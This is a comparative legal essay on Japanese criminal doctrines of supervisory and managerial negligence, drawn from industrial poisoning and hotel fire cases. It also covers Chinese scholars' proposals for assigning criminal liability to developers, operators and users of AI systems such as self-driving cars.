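# Japanese supervisory negligence and Chinese proposals on criminal liability for AI harm

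## What supervisory and managerial negligence mean in Japanese law

Under the Japanese criminal law doctrine of supervisory negligence (監督過失), a court can convict a manager over deaths or injuries that began with a subordinate's carelessness if the manager failed to direct or check that subordinate. Managerial negligence (管理過失) applies to a manager who failed to set up safe equipment, staffing or procedures, whether or not a subordinate was careless. Criminal lawyers in China have long drawn on Japanese negligence theory, and some of them now ask whether the same reasoning can apply to people who develop or operate AI systems. Like the president of a hotel that catches fire, these people may be far from the harm when it happens. In *「危険の予見可能性」及び「情報収集義務」概念登場に至る過失犯論史の探究*, a history of Japanese negligence theory, the Japanese scholar Kawahara (川原, 2023) expects that after an accident with self-learning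 technology, it will be extremely hard to decide whether a developer or manufacturer could have foreseen the harm.

The doctrine developed largely within Japan. Japan took much of its criminal theory from Germany, but *日本刑法上監督過失之定位與問題* (Hsieh 謝, 2020), a Taiwanese study of the Japanese debate, reports that German law has no equivalent concept. Until about 1970, Japanese prosecutors pursued the person who started a fire but not the building's owner. Some scholars trace the idea back further, to a 1938 ruling that a doctor who lets an unqualified person prepare medicines has a duty to supervise that person closely.

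### The offence and its elements

Under Article 38 of Japan's Penal Code, an act without criminal intent, such as a negligent one, is a crime only if a provision makes it one. For managers, the relevant provision is Article 211(1), professional negligence causing death or injury (業務上過失致死傷罪). A person who kills or injures someone by neglecting the care that their work requires faces up to five years' imprisonment or a fine of up to one million yen. The penalties for ordinary negligence are much lower. Ikeda's (池田) *刑事過失責任が問われる根拠* gives maximum fines of 300,000 yen for an injury and 500,000 yen for a death.

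"Professional" is slightly misleading here. Sato (佐藤) explains in *刑法二一一条一項における業務上過失及び重大な過失の概念* that courts apply it to any activity dangerous to life or limb that a person carries on repeatedly by virtue of a position in social life. Such an activity can be a hobby, and even a first attempt counts if the person means to continue. Sato thinks courts broadened the word to cover careless motorists when the penalty for ordinary negligence was tiny and the Code had no offence of gross negligence, and he doubts that the wording supports this reading. A factory head or hotel president fits the word's ordinary meaning.

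The prosecutor must first show that the defendant had a duty of care, which consists of a duty to foresee the harmful result and a duty to take steps against it. Because the law cannot require the impossible, the first duty presupposes that the result was foreseeable and the second that it was avoidable. The prosecutor must also show that the breach caused the harm. When the breach is an omission, causation and avoidability overlap, because the court has to ask what would have happened if the defendant had done what the duty required. Hsieh would treat them separately because avoidability concerns whether the duty is fair, and it makes no sense to demand a precaution that would not have prevented the harm.

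Most Japanese scholars require "concrete" foreseeability, which means that the defendant must have been able to foresee the essential part of the chain of events, but not its every detail. Minamata disease was a poisoning caused by eating fish contaminated by a chemical plant's waste water. In the criminal case over it, the Fukuoka High Court found in 1982 that it was enough that the defendants could have foreseen toxic substances in the waste water. The court did not ask whether they could have foreseen organic mercury, the actual poison.

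### Three theories and one driver

Scholars also disagree about what negligence consists of. On the older theory (旧過失論), it is essentially a mental failure, in that the defendant could have foreseen the result but did not. On the newer theory (新過失論), it is essentially a failure to act as a careful person in that position would have acted to avoid the result, with foreseeability as a condition. The sense-of-unease theory (危惧感説), which the criminal law scholar Fujiki Hideo championed, is an offshoot of the newer theory with a lower threshold, under which a vague but reasonable fear of harm is enough to oblige a person to take precautions.

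Suppose that a driver comes to a crossing where drivers ought to slow to 30 km/h. He slows to 30, a child runs out, and the child dies. Under the older theory in its plain form he is in trouble, since any driver can foresee that a child may run out. Under the newer theory he goes free, because he drove as a careful driver would, and the sense-of-unease theory leads to the same verdict. Now change the facts. Before setting out he topped up the brakes with a cheap, unlabelled fluid, which destroyed the seals in a way no mechanic had ever come across, and the car did not stop. A court that wants concrete foreseeability will probably acquit him, whichever of the first two theories it follows. Under the sense-of-unease theory he is guilty: anyone would feel uneasy about pouring an unknown liquid into a brake system, and the unease was reason enough to find out what it was. (The gap narrows if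 the court describes the "essential part" of events loosely enough. "The brakes might fail" is not so far from "something might go wrong".)

The older theory also changed. Kawahara describes a refined version in which the negligent act must carry a "substantial and unpermitted danger" of the result. Under this version, a driver who takes the crossing at 50 km/h and hits someone is guilty because driving at that speed there is dangerous in itself, regardless of the 30 km/h standard. Its supporters worried that a test based on broken standards would punish people for flukes, and they pointed out that there is usually more than one way to make an activity safe. Kawahara finds the refined test too abstract without further guidance on which acts are dangerous. He also warns against describing the history as a simple progression from the old theory to the new theory to the unease theory, rightly,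 because the theories borrowed from one another throughout.

### The Morinaga milk case

A mass poisoning made the sense-of-unease theory a live issue. In the summer of 1955, more than a hundred infants died and thousands fell ill after drinking arsenic-contaminated powdered milk made at the Morinaga company's Tokushima factory.

The factory used disodium phosphate to stabilise the milk. According to Nakashima (中島, 2013), in *科学技術のリスク評価における非専門家の役割*, the factory used a reagent-grade chemical in trial production and then switched to an unspecified grade for full production. In 1955, instead of disodium phosphate, a supplier delivered a deposit from the pipes of a plant that made alumina from bauxite. A chemical firm had arranged to have the deposit decoloured and then sold it under the wrong name. On appeal, the Takamatsu High Court put its arsenic content at between 4.2 and 6.3 per cent. At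 the dose the factory used, an arsenic content of 0.03 per cent would have been harmless.

Prosecutors charged the factory manager and the production chief mainly with direct negligence, for ordering an industrial chemical without specifying its grade and putting it into baby food without a chemical test. On 20 October 1962 the trial judges, on their own initiative, ordered the prosecutor to add a count that both men had failed to supervise their staff.

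The Tokushima District Court acquitted both in 1963. Kawahara notes that commentators regard this as the first Japanese criminal judgment to use the reliance principle (信頼の原則), under which a person may normally count on others to act properly. In 1966 the High Court quashed the acquittals and sent the case back. It accepted much of the chemistry behind them, including that genuine disodium phosphate never contained a dangerous amount of arsenic and that no such product was in circulation. But a buyer may receive something other than what he ordered, and a mix-up was likelier in this trade because some wholesalers took delivery in unmarked containers and added their own labels. According to Kawahara, the court held that unease about a harmful substance slipping in with an ungraded order was enough to make the danger foreseeable, and that any ordinary member of society could have felt that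 unease.

The defendants appealed again, and the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in 1969. The defence had cited a precedent on whether a death from eating blowfish was foreseeable, but the judges found its facts too different for it to apply. They treated the remaining arguments as improper grounds of appeal, so they did not endorse the sense-of-unease theory.

The district court gave its judgment on 28 November 1973, eighteen years after the poisoning, and adopted Fujiki's theory. It convicted the production chief but acquitted the factory manager because he came from the administrative side of the company, not the technical side.

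### Two kinds of fault

The distinction between supervisory and managerial negligence came after Morinaga. Hsieh credits an early version to the scholar Mitsui Makoto, who objected in 1987 that one label was being used for different kinds of fault.

The standard case of supervisory negligence is a chlorine leak at a Nippon Aerosil factory. A new, unskilled technician mishandled the equipment while running liquid chlorine into a storage tank, and the gas injured 44 people, according to the appeal judgment. His team leader had given him the job, and a section chief had assigned him to the team. The lower courts convicted four employees and the company under a statute on pollution crimes. In 1988 the Supreme Court found the section chief and the team leader guilty of professional negligence causing injury. They could have foreseen that someone without the necessary knowledge would mishandle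 the valves if left alone, and they should have trained him and let him operate the valves only under a skilled colleague's direction.

The textbook example of managerial negligence is the 1982 fire at the Hotel New Japan in Tokyo, which a guest started by smoking in bed. The hotel's president was held criminally liable for the missing sprinklers and untrained staff. Most of the cases involve fires, but Hsieh also lists the conviction of a health ministry official who let HIV-contaminated blood products stay in use. Funayama (船山), in *輸送安全を担う企業トップの過失犯*, discusses a more recent case, in which a ski-tour bus ran off the road at Karuizawa in January 2016, killing fifteen people including both drivers. In June 2023 the Nagano District Court convicted the bus company's president and its operations manager, and both appealed.

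Supervisory and managerial negligence are not sharply distinct. Sprinklers and alarms are little use without people who can work them, so a bad safety system nearly always includes some bad supervision. Hsieh keeps the distinction for convenience and doubts that it matters much in theory, but it does affect how foreseeability is proved. In a supervisory case, the prosecutor has to prove first that it was foreseeable that the subordinate would make a mistake, and then that the mistake would foreseeably hurt someone. The first step may not arise in a managerial case, because there may be no mistake by a subordinate.

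### Omissions and personal fault

Most Japanese scholars treat both kinds as crimes of omission because the manager is accused of failing to do something, such as install equipment, train staff or carry out checks. A bystander who fails to prevent a death commits no homicide offence, so the prosecutor must also show that the defendant was a guarantor, someone the law makes responsible for controlling the danger. For accidents in which many people each failed to act, Tanii (谷井), in *過失不作為の競合事案における個人の注意義務の論定*, proposes first identifying the danger, then who was a guarantor against it, and only then what that person's duty of care required. Without the second step, almost anyone in a large organisation could become a defendant.

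A minority holds that the hotelier's negligence is an act, because he went on inviting guests into an unsafe building. They compare him to a motorist who drives without looking, whom nobody describes as having "omitted" to look. Hsieh leans toward this view. If the hotelier wanted a particular guest dead and steered him into the unsafe building in the hope of a fire, we would call that an act, and it is hard to see why the hotelier's state of mind should change the answer. The distinction matters because a prosecutor who can point to a dangerous act does not need to identify a guarantor.

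Either way, the manager is liable for personal fault. Vicarious liability, where an employer pays for an employee's wrong simply because of the relationship, belongs to civil law. Japanese criminal law divides intentional offenders into principals and accomplices, but Hsieh explains that this division does not apply to negligence. Each person is therefore negligent only if they breached a duty of their own and could themselves have foreseen the harm. In the Aerosil case, the technician was at fault for how he worked the valves, and the team leader for letting him work alone. The section chief, who was less directly involved, was at fault for where he had placed the technician and what he had failed to insist on.

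### What the early critics doubted

Few critics of the 1973 Morinaga judgment objected to the conviction. Kawahara records that some thought the factory head should have been convicted too. They argued that if a factory head escapes liability because he does not understand the technology, executives will learn that it is safest to know nothing and leave everything to the engineers.

Critics objected to the reasoning, saying that punishing people over a vague unease breaks the principle of culpability, which ties punishment to personal blame. The theory's defenders answered that people constantly avoid harm by following sensible routines, without picturing the harm. Kawahara finds this answer incomplete because something has to prompt the routine. He looks to a duty to gather information, which requires anyone who runs a hazardous activity to find out what its dangers are. Japanese writers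 adapted this duty from the German theorist Karl Engisch, with accidents involving new technology in mind.

Inoue Yuji (井上, 1981), in *監督者の刑事過失について（二）*, made the more basic objection that Morinaga was not a case of supervisory negligence. The 1973 judgment treated an uncharged deputy in the production section as the person primarily responsible for ordering a graded chemical, and the production chief as his supervisor. Yet the chief had told the deputy that industrial grade would do. Inoue argued that it is absurd to blame a man for failing to make his subordinate disobey him. Supervisory negligence requires a fixed standard of conduct that both people know and from which the subordinate then departs. If the chief had ordered reagent grade and the deputy had bought industrial grade on his own initiative, the chief's negligence could have been supervisory. Because the chief had approved industrial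 grade, his negligence was direct. The argument seems right on the facts, and it applies to any workplace where the rule that someone supposedly broke did not exist beforehand.

Inoue held that foreseeability of the result was central to negligence, and he accepted that he would probably have had to acquit on the facts as the courts had found them. He thought both defendants guilty only because he read the record differently. In his view, the labelling, inner packaging and appearance of the delivered chemical should have shown that something was wrong with it, and the factory had no procedure for confirming what it had received.

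His main opponent was the lawyer Yoneda, who thought foreseeability could not limit liability inside organisations, because a superior can foresee nearly any mistake. Yoneda asked whether the superior's trust in the subordinate was reasonable, and by that test he approved the factory manager's acquittal. Inoue replied that the two tests differ little in substance when properly applied, but that framing the question as one of trust makes judges more likely to clear the superior and convict the subordinate. He gave the example of an operation in which a nurse connected an electric scalpel wrongly and the patient was severely burned. Yoneda supported the surgeon's acquittal, arguing that the surgeon could trust an experienced nurse. Inoue thought the scalpel's weak cutting or the abnormal heart trace could have alerted the surgeon, and his approach pointed towards convicting the surgeon and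 clearing the nurse.

Others objected to the doctrine as a whole, because it widened criminal negligence when post-war theory had been trying to narrow it. Hsieh answers that the doctrine adds no new theory, since courts apply the ordinary elements of negligence to facts that earlier prosecutors had overlooked. The elements are indeed the same, but managers whom prosecutors used to leave alone can now be charged. The scholar Sakuma Osamu replied more bluntly that, without the doctrine, an owner who put profit ahead of lives would escape punishment while the employees who made mistakes on the night went to prison.

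## How the fire judgments decided which managers were guilty

Between November 1990 and November 1993, the Supreme Court of Japan ruled on four fires that, by its own counts, had killed 299 people. It upheld the convictions of five managers and cleared three others. None of the eight had started a fire, and all four buildings were badly prepared for one. Guilt depended mostly on how much power each person had over the missing precautions.

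Two roles under Japan's Fire Service Act matter in all four cases. The management-authority holder (管理権原者) is the person with legal authority over a building's management, often the company president. That person must appoint a fire manager (防火管理者) to draw up a fire plan, run drills and maintain equipment. The Act has its own penalties, but the managers in these cases stood trial for professional negligence causing death or injury. In the Taiyo department store case, the Supreme Court (最高裁判所) explained that the Act only spells out a general duty of care, which falls on any business that uses a building full of people.

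### The president of the Hotel New Japan

The Hotel New Japan had ten storeys, about 420 rooms and a complicated Y-shaped plan. When its president took office in May 1979, the hotel was already breaking the law. Two months earlier, it had missed a deadline to fit sprinklers almost throughout the building or divide it into fire-resistant compartments. Sekizawa (関澤, 2021) explains in *千日デパート* that Parliament had extended such rules to existing buildings because of the Taiyo fire. Five of the seven main guest floors still had neither sprinklers nor compartments when the hotel burned.

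The president insisted on approving even small payments, and he cut spending so hard that nobody serviced the fire doors or the emergency loudspeakers. He also cut the staff heavily without having the fire plan revised to match. During his presidency the hotel held one perfunctory fire drill, in October 1981, after repeated complaints from the fire authorities. Inspectors came about every six months and listed the faults each time, and from July 1979 they pressed the hotel almost monthly about the sprinklers or compartments.

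At about 3.16 a.m. on 8 February 1982, a guest's cigarette set fire to the bed in room 938. An employee put out the visible flames with an extinguisher, but they returned a minute later, and the door to the corridor was open. Within about ten minutes the room and the corridor had flashed over, meaning nearly everything combustible there ignited at once. None of the staff thought of ringing the alarm bell or closing the fire doors, and they called the fire brigade late.

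The Supreme Court (最高裁判所) counted 32 dead and 24 injured. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency (消防庁), in *３名以上の死者の発生したホテル火災（昭和55年以降）*, lists 33 dead and 34 injured. The extra death is probably that of the guest who started the fire. Prosecutors left his death out of the charges, according to Matsumiya's commentary on two lower-court rulings, *川治プリンスホテル火災事件控訴審判決とホテルニュージャパン火災事件第一審判決* (松宮, 1988). Matsumiya's own figures are one higher, however, with 34 deaths, 33 of them included in the charges.

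The Supreme Court held that the president's control of the hotel, in fact as well as on paper, was enough to give him a duty to prevent fires and limit the harm they did. The hotel's general manager was its fire manager, so the Court divided the work between them. The president had to handle anything beyond the fire manager's authority himself, including the sprinklers. The fire manager was responsible for the fire plan, the drills and the maintenance, and the president had to make sure he did this work. The president's failure to install sprinklers was therefore managerial negligence, and his failure to make the general manager hold drills was supervisory negligence.

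The Court thought the president could easily have foreseen that, unless he corrected the hotel's fire safety defects, a fire might go unnoticed for too long, the staff might fail to put it out, and guests who did not know the way out might die. The judges did not require him to have predicted a cigarette in room 938, which he could hardly have done. They reasoned that a hotel that lodges strangers day and night always carries a danger of fire. The president had known since taking office that the ninth and tenth floors had neither sprinklers nor compartments, and he had long known that the plan, the drills and the maintenance were inadequate.

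The last step was avoidability. The lower courts had worked out how the fire would have developed in a compliant building. Sprinklers would have come on as flames began to spread along the ceiling of room 938 and, barring something unusual, would have kept the fire in that room. Compartments with fire-resistant walls and self-closing steel doors would have confined it to that room and about two neighbouring ones. Flames might still have climbed from window to window to the tenth floor, but only after a considerable time, and the corridors would not have filled with smoke too thick to escape through. If the staff had also practised raising the alarm and leading guests out, there was a high probability that the hotel would have avoided the deaths and injuries. The Supreme Court found this reasoning sound. The estimate covered all the precautions together, and nobody had to show that a particular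 guest would have survived.

According to Matsumiya, the president's lawyers argued at trial that the previous owner had left the sprinkler work undone, the hotel was short of money, the president had trusted his fire manager and the authorities, and the night staff's blunders broke the causal link. The trial court answered that the hotel could have afforded the work if the president had decided to do it. It found the blunders foreseeable because he knew the staff had no proper training, and it rejected the argument about trust because his own decisions on staffing and money had obstructed fire safety. The president received three years in prison, and the fire manager received eighteen months, suspended for five years.

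### An outsider's torch and an empty post

A fire at the Kawaji Prince Hotel in Tochigi on 20 November 1980 killed forty-five people. A construction worker cutting an iron fence with an acetylene torch let the flame into a gap in the outer wall of the women's bath. Smoke spread from the new wing through a connecting corridor into the old wing and up its open staircases.

The defendant was formally only a director. Her husband was the representative director, but he had lost interest in the business. She worked at the hotel every day, directed the staff and commissioned building work, and the general manager needed her approval for anything beyond small purchases. The Supreme Court (最高裁判所) held that she and her husband together had the highest authority over the hotel. Because the hotel had no fire manager, and no employee did that job in practice, she had to draw up the fire plan herself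 or order a senior employee to do so, and then hold drills.

Building law also required fire doors in the corridor and fire-resistant enclosures around the stairs. She knew their purpose from official recommendations. The Supreme Court accepted that they would have kept the old wing clear of smoke for at least thirty minutes, long enough for trained staff to lead everyone out even with some confusion. Getting everyone out would have required both the doors and the drills.

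The hotelier's guilt was not reduced by the fact that an outsider had caused the fire. According to Matsumiya, she received two and a half years in prison, her husband received the same term suspended, and the construction worker received eighteen months, also suspended. The Tokyo High Court justified sentencing her more harshly than the worker by saying that the public expects a hotelier to protect guests from fire, whatever its cause. Only one earlier fire case had led to unsuspended prison terms for managers who had not started the fire.

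### The objection to "once a fire breaks out"

Matsumiya, writing after the lower-court rulings of 1987 but before the Supreme Court's, criticized how both courts had handled foreseeability. They had asked only whether people might die *once a fire broke out*. He pointed out that the president of the New Japan had actually foreseen this, not just been able to foresee it. The trial court had found that the president knew of the defects, which for Matsumiya amounted to knowing that guests could die in a fire.

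Matsumiya held that a negligent offender must have been able to foresee the same thing that an intentional offender actually foresees. If awareness that a fire could kill people were concrete enough for intent, the president would be guilty of murder. He thought this awareness too vague for murder and concluded that it was too vague for negligence as well. In his view, courts that convict on it are punishing bad fire safety, with the deaths as a condition of punishment, and he saw this as leading toward the sense-of-unease theory.

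The Supreme Court kept the formula in 1990 and again in 1993. It did not address the dilemma about murder, but its rulings partly answer the criticism that the formula is vague. In both hotel cases the judges tied foreseeability to defects that the defendant knew about, and they set out the steps between the first flame and the deaths, leaving open only the cause and time of the fire. Foreseeability in this sense is much more than unease, though less than many supporters of concrete foreseeability would like. The dilemma about murder also looks weaker than it first seems. Criminal lawyers usually want some acceptance of death before they speak of intent, and a hotelier who knows what a fire would do but trusts that there will not be one has not accepted anybody's death.

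Matsumiya's practical complaint is more convincing. An offence that depends on deaths is poorly suited to enforcing fire safety, because the prosecutor must prove what would have happened if the building had been well run. In the Kawaji case, the trial court dropped the charge about the outdoor emergency stairs because better stairs would not have saved anyone in that fire, even though there was a duty to improve them. The Fire Service Act's own penalties did not help either. The authorities had never issued a formal order to the Kawaji Prince. About five months before the New Japan fire, they had ordered that hotel to install sprinklers, but had given it a year to comply. Matsumiya wanted a less troublesome remedy, through legislation if necessary.

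### Three guilty men in the Sennichi building

Each of the two hotels clearly had someone in charge. The Sennichi building in Osaka housed two businesses: a department store on the lower floors and a cabaret on the seventh, run by a subsidiary of the store's owner. The store closed at nine in the evening and the cabaret at eleven. In between, a few guards watched floors full of clothing and bedding, and they could reach the cabaret only by an outside telephone line.

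On the night of 13 May 1972 a fire of unknown cause started on the third floor, where electricians were working. It killed 118 people. The guards fled and forgot to telephone the cabaret, and smoke rose through a lift shaft, two staircases and a ventilation duct. The only safe way down was a staircase behind the cloakroom, used by the cabaret's employees. Sekizawa reports that only two of the about 181 people in the cabaret took it, the cloakroom attendant and a hostess who went home that way. The cabaret also had a fabric escape chute, but the staff did not know how to open its mouth, and people fell to their deaths sliding down the outside.

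The Supreme Court (最高裁判所) upheld three convictions, each for a different failure. The store's fire manager was a section chief in its management department. His lawyers argued that no regulation required the store to close its fire shutters after hours, and that the tenant who had ordered the electrical work should have supplied someone to watch it. The Court replied that the store had to take whatever precautions it could, even if no regulation required them, because a fire among unattended goods would spread easily.

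But the Supreme Court asked less of the fire manager than the High Court had. The High Court would have required him to close nearly every shutter on the first four floors each night. The Supreme Court considered only the measures that would have mattered in this fire: closing the third-floor shutters except the two that the electricians needed open, posting someone there to close the critical one if fire broke out, and having a way to warn the cabaret. The fire manager could have used his own authority to order the shutters closed and a guard posted, or asked his superior to do so.

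The cabaret's own fire manager was guilty because he had never held an evacuation drill for a fire on the floors below. The judges thought he would have worked out that the cloakroom staircase was the safest if he had imagined a fire downstairs and checked the routes, even though fire officials who attended a drill the year before had not told him. He was not excused by the fact that the guards forgot to telephone.

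The third man was the president of the cabaret company. He knew that the damaged chute had not been repaired, and from this and other signs he knew that his fire manager was not holding proper drills, yet he did not check. His failure to check was supervisory negligence in the narrow sense. The Supreme Court did not say that he should have run the drills himself. A president can ordinarily leave them to a competent subordinate, but the unrepaired chute gave this one a reason to stop relying on his fire manager.

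### Why nobody was guilty at Taiyo

The Taiyo department store in Kumamoto caught fire during business hours on the afternoon of 29 November 1973, eighteen months after the Sennichi fire, and 104 people died. The fire spread up a staircase lined with boxes of bedding. The store had never had a fire plan or held a drill, despite repeated warnings. Builders had removed an emergency staircase during renovation, and the store had not replaced it.

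Prosecutors charged the president, a managing director and three lower-ranking men. The president and the managing director died before the trial court ruled. The trial court acquitted the other three. The Fukuoka High Court (福岡高等裁判所) convicted them and gave them suspended sentences, but the Supreme Court restored the acquittals in 1991.

The personnel director, the most senior of the three, sat on the board and knew about the danger. The High Court found that he had learned by 1971 that the store had no fire plan, and the day after the Sennichi fire he pinned up the newspaper report for the staff. The directors met most mornings over tea, and the High Court thought he should have raised the matter there or spoken to the president, who would probably have listened.

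The Supreme Court disagreed about whose duty it was. In a company, fire safety normally falls on the representative director, here the president, and not on the board. Other directors must monitor him under commercial law, but failing to press the board for action does not in itself make them negligent over deaths in a fire. They can be liable only in special circumstances, such as when the president cannot be expected to handle fire safety properly. Taiyo's president owned nearly all the shares, gave orders to everyone and walked the shop floor almost daily picking up cigarette ends. The personnel director had no fire duties of his own, so he had no duty to advise the president on fire safety. This sets a very high bar, since the judges found no special circumstances even though the president had ignored the fire authorities for years.

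The second defendant was the section chief in charge of sales on the third floor. He also held the title of "person responsible for sources of fire" (火元責任者), but this covered the use of flames and heaters, and nobody had told him to train staff to fight fires. The case against him therefore depended on what he did during the fire. He saw a burning box on the stairs, called for an extinguisher and began dragging other boxes away. About a minute later the fire burst into the shop. If he had stepped onto the landing, seen how large the fire was and ordered the shutter closed at once, he could have stopped it from reaching his floor. The Supreme Court accepted this but acquitted him, because that conclusion was drawn in hindsight. Colleagues who had seen more of the fire than he had reacted in the same way, and even trained staff might not have closed the shutter in time.

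The last was the fire manager, whose case shows most clearly that a title without authority does not create the duty. He was an ordinary employee in the maintenance section with no subordinates. The company had first asked a former senior official of the city fire department, who refused, so the president had the maintenance employee registered in December 1972. That month the government tightened the qualifications for fire managers. At a meeting where officials explained the change, the employee realised that he was too junior and told the personnel director, but nothing happened. The only fire-safety work he could do on his own judgment was checking and refilling extinguishers.

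The Fire Service Act's enforcement order requires a fire manager to hold a managerial or supervisory position. The Supreme Court read this to require real authority to do the job in the building. A fire manager can have that authority and still need instructions from the president or help from other departments. But this man would have had to ask his superiors to use their powers for every important step. The High Court had held that he should have drafted a fire plan and sent it to his superiors for approval. The Supreme Court held that he had no such duty, nor any duty to ask for more power or propose a better candidate, since his superiors already knew he was unsuitable.

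The store's fire manager at Sennichi differed only in degree. He too had a superior to ask, but he was a section chief in the department that guarded the building, and posting a guard was part of that department's ordinary work.

### The working test

Together, the four rulings imply a general test, though none of them states it. A manager is guilty if they had actual authority over the precautions, knew of the defects or could have found them by checking, ran premises with a standing danger, and failed to take effective measures within their power. If the danger is standing, the prosecutor need not show that the manager could have foreseen what would set it off.

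Some of these conditions mattered more than others in deciding who was guilty. Everyone at Taiyo worked amid the same danger, and the personnel director knew more about the missing fire plan than the cabaret's fire manager at Sennichi knew about his staircases. The director was acquitted because the precautions were not his to order. Nakano (中野, 2016), in *過失不作為犯の作為義務の発生根拠及び帰属主体の特定に関する、近時の最高裁判例の判断手法の分析*, describes prosecutors choosing whom to hold responsible in much the same way. Many people in an organisation can meet the foreseeability requirement, so prosecutors choose among them by looking at each person's position, duties and powers.

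Authority in this sense can be greater than a title suggests, as with the director of the Kawaji Prince, or smaller, as with Taiyo's fire manager. The test is fair to subordinates, but it can leave nobody convicted if the person with the power dies before a verdict. This happened at Taiyo, where the president held that power and the courts ultimately convicted nobody over the 104 deaths.

It was relatively easy to prove in these cases that the missing precautions would have been effective. They were ordinary ones, such as shutters, sprinklers and drills, and experts could estimate fairly well how each would have affected the spread of smoke and flame. At the two hotels, officials had told the defendants before the fires which precautions were missing.

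## Who would count as the supervisor of an AI system

In the fire cases, the Japanese courts looked for the person with real authority over the missing precautions. For an AI system, several people may share that authority: the developer who builds it and can still change it after delivery, the operator who runs it as a service, the safety operator (安全员) who watches an automated vehicle and takes over when needed, and perhaps the user. Chinese criminal lawyers disagree about which of them, if any, supervises the machine in the Japanese sense. Most of their arguments concern self-driving cars.

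### The doctrine and the Chinese accident offences

Japanese negligence theory reached Chinese readers largely through comparative textbooks and translations. Pi Yong's 2022 study of carmakers' criminal liability, *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, takes its definitions of supervisory negligence (监督过失) and managerial negligence (管理过失) from Ma Kechang's 2002 survey of foreign criminal law, and they match the Japanese ones. Pi also repeats a 2007 Chinese article's view that the doctrine grew out of the sense-of-unease theory, because a manager away from the scene cannot foresee the particular harm. The fire judgments do not support this view, since the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the convictions of absent managers without adopting that theory.

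In China, the doctrine applied most obviously to industrial accidents, since the person who runs a mine or factory is seldom the one whose mistake starts the disaster. China's Criminal Law has no separate offence of supervisory negligence, so prosecutors must use an ordinary negligence offence. Article 134 punishes people who break safety rules at work and so cause a major accident (重大责任事故罪). Article 135 punishes the managers and others directly responsible when safety equipment or conditions fall short of state rules and a major accident follows (重大劳动安全事故罪). This second offence is very close to managerial negligence. Outside the workplace, prosecutors can use the offences of causing death by negligence (过失致人死亡罪) and causing a traffic accident (交通肇事罪).

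A road test of an automated car could fall under either group. A judicial interpretation of 2000 limits the traffic offence to places under public traffic management. Pi argues that a test driver who fails to take over has broken a rule about safe testing, not a rule about driving, so the workplace offence fits better.

Negligence liability is harder to apply to defective products. Article 146 punishes making or selling products that fall below safety standards, but only if the maker acts intentionally. Huang Chenchen notes in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* (2020) that the Criminal Law does not cover negligence by producers at the production stage. On the prevailing view, a company cannot commit a negligent offence either, though prosecutors can pursue the individuals who organised, planned or carried out the harmful conduct.

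### A machine cannot be a careless employee

Yang Ning of Tianjin University explicitly proposed using the doctrine in a 2019 article, which Pi quotes. Yang argued that the driver of a partly automated car is in a position to manage and supervise the driving system. Although the system is not a person, Yang reasoned, it can be a special kind of thing that both the driver and the maker have a duty to manage. Yang added that a driver's reliance on the system might affect liability.

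Pi rejects applying supervisory negligence to the person in the driving seat. He argues that the driving system has no standing in criminal law, so nobody can be guilty of supervising it badly. In his view, managerial negligence does not fit either, because it presupposes managerial authority, whereas staying alert and taking the wheel are hands-on tasks. The person in the seat is also at the scene and can see the danger coming, so there is no need for a doctrine designed for absent managers.

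His point about standing affects every candidate for supervisor. Software can malfunction, but unlike the technician at Nippon Aerosil, it owes no duty of care and so cannot be negligent. If supervisory negligence in the narrow sense requires a negligent subordinate, an AI system cannot be that subordinate.

Managerial negligence does not require a subordinate to have been at fault. The president of the Hotel New Japan would have been at fault over the sprinklers even if the night staff had done everything right. Yang's description of the AI system as a thing to be managed fits this form of negligence. A court could treat the system as a standing danger, like a building full of sleeping guests, and ask who failed to provide monitoring, a means of stopping it, or enough trained staff. This seems a good answer for developers and operators. Pi's point about authority does not undermine it, because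 they have the authority that the person in the driving seat lacks.

Supervisory negligence can still apply in some cases, since there is often a human between the manager and the machine. Zhou Mingchuan (2025), in *論自動駕駛汽車使用者的刑事責任*, describes the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software first classified her as another vehicle and recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. A design meant to prevent false alarms then delayed emergency braking by a second. The car alerted the test driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and she braked almost a second after the collision. She had been watching a show on her phone, and the prosecutor regarded her failure to watch the road as the main cause. A Japanese court could also consider whether the people who assigned her to the car were negligent. If they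 could have foreseen that a person with little to do would stop watching the road, and nobody checked, their position would resemble that of the Aerosil section chief.

Other writers speak of supervision without applying the doctrine of supervisory negligence. Liu Renwen (2020), in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, would hold designers, makers and users liable for negligence if they neglect reasonable duties of supervision and management. In his example, an AI surgeon makes a mechanical error during a hip replacement. The doctor who should have been watching fails to step in and finish the operation, so the patient needs another one. Liu Renwen would convict the doctor, but for the doctor's own direct negligence, with no careless subordinate involved.

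### Developers who keep control after the sale

Pi would place most of the responsibility on the developer. (He and Huang write "producer", 生产者, and Huang includes research and design in the term.) Pi begins with the gaps in the existing offences. The traffic offence does not apply to a developer, who does not drive. The product offence needs a safety standard, and fully self-driving cars had none when he wrote. A strict standard would delay the technology, and he compares a lax one to a licence to kill, because a developer that met it could treat compensation for deaths as a business cost. Even a sensible standard would describe the car only as it left the factory, and a system that keeps learning from bad roads and bad drivers may behave quite differently later. Pi thinks this learning can break the causal link between making the car and the crash.

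He therefore proposes safety duties that continue for as long as the car is in use. The developer would have to monitor the driving software, issue updates, and block unauthorised changes, including those the system makes by learning on its own. If the monitoring revealed serious danger, or someone in the car pressed an emergency button, the developer would have to bring the car to safety remotely. In serious cases, developers who refused to carry out these duties would be guilty of a new offence.

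Pi says expressly that this is not a duty of supervision and management (监督管理义务), so he is not proposing to extend the Japanese doctrine, but his reasoning is very close to it. He gives the duty to the developer because nobody else, including the authorities, has such direct power over cars on the road. The Japanese courts held the hotel president responsible for the sprinklers for much the same reason. The offence Pi proposes would be narrower, because "refuses" (拒不履行) suggests a developer that knows its duty and chooses not to perform it, while managerial negligence also covers a manager who never thought about the matter.

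Huang derives similar duties from the law of omissions. A developer who leaves a dangerous product in circulation commits an offence by omission if it had a duty to act, and Huang bases that duty on exclusive control over the events leading to the harm. The maker of an ordinary car has such control only indirectly, because it knows about the defect and the buyer does not. The developer of an AI product has direct control, because it can usually reach the product through a central server. Huang therefore argues that, besides warning customers and recalling the product, the developer must remotely disable a defective system and, where possible, repair it remotely. After a Tesla on autopilot hit a white trailer in Florida in 2016, killing the person in the car, the company sent improved software to all its cars with that system.

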